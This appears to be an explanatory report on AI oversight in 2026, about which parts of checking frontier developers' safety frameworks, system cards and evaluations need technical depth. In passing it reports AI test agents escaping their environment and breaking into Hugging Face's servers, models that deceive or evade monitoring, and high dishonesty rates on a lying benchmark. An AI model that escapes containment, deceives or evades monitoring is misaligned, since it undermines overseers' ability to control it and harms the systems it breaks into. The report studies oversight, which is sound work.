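# Which AI oversight judgments require technical depth and which do not

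## What does an AI overseer decide, and what is technical depth?

AI oversight is the checking of AI systems, and of the companies that build them, by people outside the teams that do the building. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Its basic unit is the oversight judgment, a decision about whether something a developer has claimed or done is acceptable. A state official makes an oversight judgment when they read an incident report and take no further action, as does a company director who approves a launch based on the safety team's summary.

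Many of the people who make these judgments have never trained a model or run a laboratory test. That hardly matters for some judgments, which a patient reader with the right documents will make as well as an engineer, but it matters a great deal when the developer holds the evidence and decides how to present it. A company can choose its results, wording and order so that even true statements suggest a conclusion they do not support. This is called developer framing, and a reader who cannot redo the underlying work may have no way to notice it.

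### The overseers and their documents

Legislators first decide which companies a law covers and how large a harm has to be before it counts. By October 2026, three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI. State agencies then apply the laws. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology advises each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Europe's main overseer is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways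 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run their own evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Company boards oversee from inside the company, and SB 53 requires large developers to show their directors, every quarter, the safety concerns that staff raise through an anonymous internal channel. Watchdog groups read what developers publish and complain when it falls short. In California, any member of the public may report an incident to the state.

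Courts usually get involved after something has gone wrong, and they can face the hardest mixes of legal and technical questions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" given a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if the case goes to judgment, a judge may have to decide what a competent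 engineer would have foreseen.

Nearly all these overseers work from the same three kinds of document, which the developer normally writes. A safety framework sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample framework from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers monitoring after release, independent outside assessors and who in the company is responsible for each risk. A system card describes a particular model's tests and safeguards, and the developer publishes it with the model. An incident report describes something that went wrong. California's version includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time.

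### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it at least yearly, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards) and how it uses outside assessors. By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can include in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from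 using its models internally. It must also report what the law defines as critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain listed kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who report a serious danger, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

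The EU's AI Act applies more widely. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A Code of Practice, which its chairs describe in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, turns these duties into procedures. A company that signs must send the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market and notify the Office of serious incidents, in some cases within two days, according to the law firm BCLP.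 Kennedys, another law firm, adds that the provider must show why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An official can find out from the file which method a company used, but only someone who knows the methods can judge whether it was the state of the art or whether a less advanced one conclusively ruled out the risk.

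California's approach is called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. The approach therefore depends on the quality of the checking. California has since passed two laws to increase the supply of checkers, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026 state officials recommended further measures, none of them yet law, including baseline standards set by the state and independent testing at every stage of a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,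 2026).

Four outside experts advised on those proposals. The governor's office describes them as a former product leader at Google and Twitter, a professor who works on AI alignment and on legal and technical systems for AI, a former acting head of the White House science office, and a scholar of how societies govern new science. It does not mention any of them training or testing models. Whether that is a weakness depends on what kind of expertise the job required.

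### Doing the work, discussing it, and judging the people who do it

Sociologists of science face a version of this problem, since those who study physicists must learn enough physics to follow the work but rarely become physicists. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) draws on that experience to distinguish three levels of expertise. A newcomer starts with none. With effort, the newcomer may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with specialists and analyse what they do. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the science itself. Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. According to a review in American Scientist, his long study of the search for gravitational waves left him able to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not perform the experiments or work through the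 mathematics.

Collins and Evans also described discrimination, an ability that takes very little science. It means judging the specialist, or the outward features of a claim, instead of its technical content. Someone using it might check whether the specialist has the right experience or has made unreliable claims before, and whether the new claim is consistent with their last one or suspiciously convenient for them. Any reasonably informed adult can do some of this, but some of it takes local experience. Sheep farmers in Cumbria, whose hills caught radioactive fallout from Chernobyl, had dealt with the nearby Sellafield nuclear site for years and had learned to doubt its statements more than a newcomer would. (The farmers also had contributory expertise about sheep on contaminated hills, but no formal credentials, and government scientists were slow to listen to them.) A watchdog group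 that has followed one AI company through several releases could develop the same kind of local doubt.

Collins and Evans use two crashes to show the limits of discrimination. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board drove a train at high speed into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told television viewers that anyone still unconvinced could never be convinced. Other experts noticed two things the audience had missed. The organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, and wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were also no rails beyond the point of collision, where a rail might have pierced the flask.

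That December, NASA and the US aviation regulator crashed an unmanned Boeing 720 to test a jet fuel meant to make fires less likely. Viewers saw the aircraft burn, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists knew that the crash had been harsher than planned, with a steel pylon entering one engine, and that some passengers could have escaped a fire that looked worse than it was. So this demonstration made a technology look worse, while the other made one look safer than the test could establish. Collins and Evans remark that the public did seem to find Marshall unconvincing, but people who distrusted him would still not have known about the rails.

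Technical depth is enough working knowledge of a field to redo a specialist's measurement or inference, or to find fault with it. Redoing the work takes contributory expertise, but finding fault sometimes takes less. For example, someone who has spent years talking to rail engineers might well ask where the track had gone. Discrimination alone is not technical depth, because it can give an overseer reason to look harder but doesn't show where to look.

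Another reason for caution about reading from a distance is that people outside a scientific dispute tend to become certain sooner than the people in it, as Collins and Evans observe. Insiders hear the counter-arguments from their colleagues, while everyone else gets a summary that leaves out doubts. A system card is already a summary, and the version that reaches a minister or a director summarizes it further.

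Technical depth is also narrow. Collins and Evans argue that on public questions outside their specialism, scientists have no special expertise to offer and belong with the rest of the citizens. They allow that some expertise carries over, which they call referred expertise. For example, the manager of a large physics project who has done real research in a neighbouring field will understand the problems the project's specialists face. But they warn that people have often overrated this carry-over. The warning matters for AI because the evidence in a single system card can draw on several fields. A biologist can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, but may not know whether the testers let the model use search tools or try more than once. Bringing out a model's full ability in such ways is called elicitation, and it is a machine-learning skill. A security engineer can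 judge how a thief might copy the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output) without knowing any virology. A statistician may see that a study is too small to support its conclusion without understanding the pathogen or the model. Any of the three could be a review panel's "technical member" and still lack expertise in most of what the panel discusses.

### Five components of a judgment

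No one has technical depth in every area, so it helps to break an oversight judgment into smaller questions and ask who could answer each. Five kinds of question cover most cases.

| Component | What it settles | An example from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact on record | Whether something exists or happened | Did the developer publish its risk summaries by the release date? |
| Reading of a text | What the words mean and whether a case fits them | Is this edit to the framework a "material" modification? |
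| Measurement | What a test or a count produced | How often did the model complete the dangerous task in the test? |
| Inference | What the measurement implies about something nobody measured | Does that rate mean the model could not help in a real attack? |
| Value choice | Which harms, costs or errors matter more | Why more than 50 casualties, and not more than 10 or 500? |

This division is provisional, and real cases will not always fit it neatly. A single sentence that a developer might put in a system card is enough to test it: "This model does not reach our High threshold for biological risk."

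Suppose the developer's framework defines High as substantial help to a novice in making a known biological threat, and treats a ten-point gain on a laboratory-planning exam as the sign of such help. The testers gave 20 novices the model and another 20 only a search engine. The group with the model scored five points higher on average. These figures are invented.

Some of what the sentence rests on is a matter of record. Anyone with the two documents can check whether the framework in force on the release date contained a High threshold, in those words. It is also a matter of fact whether the testers used the version of the model that the company went on to release, but the answer may be in a company log that an outside expert is no more able to see than a journalist is. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, so long as they describe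 and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. Lack of access is a different problem from lack of technical depth, and training can fix only the second.

The overseer next checks whether the system card's wording matches the framework's. "Reach" could refer to the average novice or to the most successful one, and "biological risk" in the system card may be broader or narrower than "known biological threat" in the framework. A lawyer or any careful reader can find the mismatch by comparing the texts, but will want a biologist to judge whether a particular toxin counts as a known threat.

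To check the five-point gain properly, an overseer would want a biologist to look at the exam and the marking, and a machine-learning engineer to look at the elicitation. Repeating the test would also require access to the model.

Most of the technical depth is needed for the step from "five points" to "does not reach." If individual scores in each group typically spread about 15 points either side of the average, the standard error of the difference between the groups, a measure of how far chance alone would move it, is 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 4.7 points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere from about −5 to +15. Because that range includes ten points, the developer can fairly report that it did not detect a ten-point gain, but it has not shown that there is none. A statistician would see this without knowing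 any biology. No single specialist can vouch for the whole inference, though, because it also takes a biologist to judge whether a gain on a written exam means anything for laboratory work, and an engineer to judge whether a determined user could get more out of the model than the testers did.

The remaining word, "our", refers to the developer, which set the threshold at ten points and decided how sure it had to be before declaring a model below it. Both decisions reflect a view about whether it is worse to hold back a useful model or release a dangerous one. SB 53 leaves such thresholds to the developer and asks it to describe how it defines them. Under the EU's Code, the developer has to argue to the AI Office that the risk is acceptable. Directors, legislators and the public are as entitled as any scientist to an opinion on what risk is acceptable, though they will need scientists to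 tell them what a ten-point gain would mean in practice.

The components overlap even in this small case. The testers recruited novices, and the gain might have been larger or smaller with graduate students in biology. The decision to worry about one kind of attacker more than another was already a value choice, and anyone who read only the score would miss it.

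## What can a careful reader check without technical training?

Much oversight consists of comparing what a developer promised, usually in a safety framework, with a record of what it did, such as a system card, a release date or an incident report. A reader who has both can check, without technical training, whether the developer published everything it promised on schedule and then behaved as it said it would.

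In California these comparisons can have legal consequences, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, is one group that makes these comparisons. It tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

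### Dates and numbers

Promises are easiest to check when they contain a date or a number. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned to release an updated version within three months. The next version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the draft.

In that August version, xAI set a numerical condition for releasing a model: "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". A model that lies half the time or more fails this condition. MASK is a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

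A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several such cases. Anyone can see that 71.9 is more than 50. xAI gave its reasons in the model card, which the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes. The company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results did "not currently pose serious concerns". But the condition in the framework has no exception for coding models, as the post points out. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also places it just below the threshold, so she must mean dishonesty.)

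SB 53 was not yet in force when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, so the release went against xAI's policy but not the law. On 30 December 2025, days before the law took effect, xAI revised its framework to comply and kept the MASK condition word for word. The same release under the revised framework could have led to a penalty.

Judging whether the number matters is much harder. xAI uses MASK as evidence about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that "MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning disasters caused by a model whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Gallagher rejects the excuse about coding because she thinks loss of control is arguably a greater risk in models that act than in models that chat. Both are technical opinions, and comparing 71.9 with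 50 doesn't help a reader judge whether either is right.

xAI's framework has a second numerical condition. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set about biology and chemistry. According to the same blog post, xAI did not state whether it had met this one. The questions are private, so no outsider could have checked the result, but it takes only a reading of the two documents to notice that the result is missing.

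### The missing tiers

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in September 2026 was also about missing results. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires. In it, Forlini reports, OpenAI committed to assess every new model in four categories of risk and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

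OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that their system cards contain no tiers and no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". The Midas Project objects that this framework includes no assessment of loss of control, a gap that was awkward for OpenAI so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

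OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the May document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

Anyone can check the complaint against OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May document, which is less clear-cut than the accusation. It defines tiers for only three of the categories. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, so a missing tier there doesn't break a promise. OpenAI also commits to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It commits to releasing details of its risk assessments at launch, but not necessarily in the system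 card, and never promises outright to publish the tier itself.

Other passages support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. It also commits to documenting the results in the transparency reports that California requires. Under SB 53, a model's escape from its developer's control is one of the incidents that can make a risk catastrophic. A reader can therefore reasonably ask where loss of control appears in the risk summaries due at release, whether or not OpenAI was required to set a tier for it.

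A comparison with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) helps to show which gaps matter, because OpenAI reused much of its wording.

| Category in the May 2026 framework | Tiers defined? | Closest match in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Yes | Cybersecurity: High is close to Tier 2, Critical to Tier 3 |
| CBRN | Yes | Biological and chemical: High is close to Tier 2, Critical to Tier 3 |
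| Harmful manipulation | No | None |
| Loss of control | Yes, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of it |

The definition of Critical in cybersecurity is almost word for word the definition of Tier 3, so someone who read that Astra was Critical could work out the missing tier. In that category, OpenAI may have left out little more than a label. But most of what the loss of control tiers describe, such as a model's ability to deceive or evade monitoring, has no rated category in the older framework. OpenAI could argue that its self-improvement results cover some of this, since it names self-improvement as one source of loss of control risk. Even so, the Midas Project's case is much stronger on loss of control than on the other categories.

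The comparison depends on having the right version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. To check whether OpenAI kept its word over Astra, a reader needs to find out which text was in force on the day of release and whether the company had specified those safeguards by then, neither of which requires engineering knowledge.

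### "In conjunction with"

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The dispute began over the wording of a table and turned into a technical question that OpenAI itself had no reliable way to answer.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that lists the risks and required safeguards for each such level. The row for High cybersecurity lists two risks. The first is that attackers will be able to automate and scale up their operations. The second is that a model could get around OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring if it has this ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions,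 such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column includes protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, but it does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified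 them before the release.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the table. Safeguards presumably answer the risks listed beside them, and the risk that calls for misalignment safeguards appears only together with autonomy. But the autonomy condition appears in one column and not in the next. OpenAI's case is also weakened by a second table in the framework, where the proposed response to long-range autonomy is a misalignment safeguards report for any model rated High in any category. If autonomy was always a condition, it is hard to see why cybersecurity needed its own entry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version written before the dispute, treats cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which fits the watchdog's reading better than OpenAI's.

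These arguments call for legal skill rather than technical depth. An engineer has no particular advantage in deciding whether a condition in one column governs a duty in the next. A careful reader will notice the mismatch but may need a lawyer to explain its consequences. One legal question is whether it matters that a company explains what it meant only after its critics could have relied on what it wrote. Another is whether the note in the system card clarified the framework or changed it, since SB 53 would require OpenAI to justify a change publicly. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and a judge might treat it differently.

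If a judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated any, "based on proxy evaluations and confirmed by internal expert judgments". A proxy evaluation measures something related to an ability when no good direct test of that ability exists. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no robust way to set a threshold for it.

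The other evidence points both ways. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, a US government testing center, found that the model was still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes weaknesses in long-horizon planning and in adapting when earlier assumptions proved wrong. Someone who builds such tests might be able to say whether tens of hours of hunting for bugs is a better measure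 of real autonomy than the failed attack scenarios, but most lawyers and legislators could not.

Even so, a reader with no training could notice that OpenAI had used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, even though it had no definitive evidence. For long-range autonomy, it also had no robust test that could rule the capability out, but it treated the absence of evidence as enough. The company may have had a good reason, since the model had passed all of OpenAI's indicator tests for cybersecurity, whereas autonomy had no agreed threshold. But an overseer is entitled to ask for that reason, and could know to ask just from reading "cannot rule out" in one part of the card and "do not yet have evidence" in another.

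In an easily missed passage of the system card, OpenAI also admits that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal use. That made it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had met the disputed requirement anyway. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

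### When the assessment is there

In these disputes the outside reader found a gap or a contradiction. Reading is much less useful when the developer has published the assessment it promised and that assessment is complete and consistent.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card contains an error that anyone who can count could find and resolve. In the text, OpenAI credits an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with solving an attack scenario called Leaked Token, but in the table above it, that model fails the scenario and GPT-5.2-Codex passes. The table is probably right, because its passes match the overall rates that OpenAI gives for the two models, 9 out of 15 (60%) and 8 out of 15 (53%). The error is trivial, though, and finding it doesn't help a reader judge whether the 15 scenarios resemble a real attack.

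The same reader will see that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in another cybersecurity test, because of what it calls infrastructure challenges, and has good reason to ask the company about the other six. To judge the answer, the reader would need to know whether those six were unusually hard or much like the rest, and whether the test was good to begin with. Those judgments take different skills from checking that an evaluation exists.

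Sometimes neither careful reading nor technical training is enough, because only the developer has the necessary records. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, but only Google's internal records could settle this.

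### The incentive to promise less

xAI got into trouble because it had published a number. OpenAI's position in September was easier to defend, partly because it had written "where appropriate and practicable". A company lawyer comparing the two would probably advise against numbers.

SB 53 does little to discourage this, because it penalizes a developer for breaking its promises but does not require the promises to be good. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and that it can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The company would have to justify a material change publicly, but nobody has to accept the justification.

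Gallagher's main example is Anthropic. Under its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would add specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, thinner document for legal purposes, which had risk tiers but, in her account, no binding measures attached to them. In February 2026 it also dropped the commitment to pause from the original policy. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its account is not neutral, but others have noticed the change. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Anthropic still ranked first of the companies graded, with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges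 even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Competition, as well as the law, may lead companies to weaken their promises. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Legal force does not always make promises weaker. xAI kept its MASK threshold when SB 53 made it enforceable. Its August framework focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people, and the December version lowered that figure to fifty, the number in the law. A watchdog can catch changes in either direction by keeping old copies and comparing them with new ones.

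More precise promises would be easier for the watchdog to check, but they also put pressure on the people who run the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced a costly slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. If a company did give in to that pressure, someone comparing its system card with its framework would find nothing wrong.

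## What does it take to interpret an evaluation result?

When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Its older model o1 had also scored 59%. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice create a known biological threat, so in its view o3 could not yet do this. A careful reader could confirm that the system card contained a test, a score and a conclusion. Deciding whether the score supports the conclusion is harder, because the testers made several choices that could each have changed the answer.

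| Step | What the overseer needs to know | What a reader without training can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What the questions ask and how the testers mark the answers | The format, if the developer states it, but rarely its effect on the score |
| Version | Exactly which model the testers used, and with which safeguards | Whether the card names the version, though only the developer's logs can confirm it |
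| Elicitation | How many attempts, which tools and how much effort went into the test | Whether the card describes these, but not whether they were enough |
| Baseline | Whose performance the developer compares the score with | Most of it |
| Uncertainty | How far chance could have moved the score | Simple counts, but not more complicated designs |
| Argument | Why the score implies that the model is safe | Whether the developer gives an argument, but often not whether it is right |

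### Format, version and effort

The tie between o3 and o1 depended on the format of the questions. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The models may have tied on the easier format because both had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI did nothing underhand, since it stated the format and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a lay reader who saw "single select multiple choice" would have had no reason to suspect that o3 would score nine points higher than o1 in a harder format.

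A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and versions change quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and then a newer one about a month later. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. An official who relied on the first round of tests would have underestimated the newer version, though both had the same name.

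Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a single model that Anthropic released under two names in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for users whom Anthropic has vetted. Tests on Mythos are better evidence of what the model can do, but Fable's results better reflect what the public can get out of it. A reader who knows this can at least check which version a result comes from.

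How evaluators elicit a model's abilities can change its score more than switching to a new model does. Google DeepMind once reported that its model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of a similar test called RE-Bench, although the evaluation group METR had already obtained 0.51 with the model's predecessor. Anthropic cautioned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why its own were so much lower.

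Low effort in testing makes a dangerous model look safer. A real attacker can retry, add tools and fix a badly formatted answer, so a test that allows none of this sets only a lower bound on the danger. Any reader can check whether a developer discloses the number of attempts. To judge whether the prompts and tools were good enough, an overseer needs someone who has done this kind of work and can see the details. Developers now seem to give this work, known as elicitation, more space in their reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on elicitation and on independent outside testing.

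### Better than whom?

A score means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. The new model did somewhat better, which could be reassuring or worrying depending on how capable the earlier ones were. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

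The scores are the same, but they look much more worrying. The improved comparison also has a flaw. Reed and colleagues disclose in a caption that the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. Someone with no knowledge of biology could find that caption and see that the difference favors the model.

The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model gives novices no meaningful help, a score above experts' on an exam is a warning sign but doesn't disprove it. A novice may be unable to use the model's answers, or may be able to find the same information with a search engine. The most direct test is to give some novices the model and others only the internet, then compare how often each group succeeds.

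### What chance can hide

Suppose testers send a model 100 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model would comply with a fraction *p* of such requests, the probability of 100 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. A model with a 1% failure rate would therefore still refuse all 100 requests about 37% of the time. The probability falls to 5%, the usual cut-off, when *p* is about 3%, so the test rules out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

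A model that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 3%. At 3%, a million such requests would produce 30,000 failures. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so testers would need about three million trials without a failure to get the limit down to one in a million.

Any reader can do this division, but it takes more knowledge to check the assumption that the 100 requests resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Attackers choose their wording to get past the safeguards, so their success rate could be far above the limit the test appears to set. Small samples also give imprecise estimates when the model does succeed. The 3 successes in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

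Experiments on people have the same difficulty, with fewer trials and higher costs. The largest public one on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them the techniques.

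Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that AI doesn't help novices make viruses, because nine successes among 153 people are too few to tell. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters, and also with AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

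Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis deserves less weight than the main result, because they had not planned it in advance and turned to it after so few people finished.

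The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chances five or ten times. Models of the same generation were beating experts on written biology tests, so someone who had read only those scores might have expected a dramatic effect. Hong and colleagues found that participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, especially about DNA sequences. High test scores can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and poor elicitation can have the opposite effect. These findings may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

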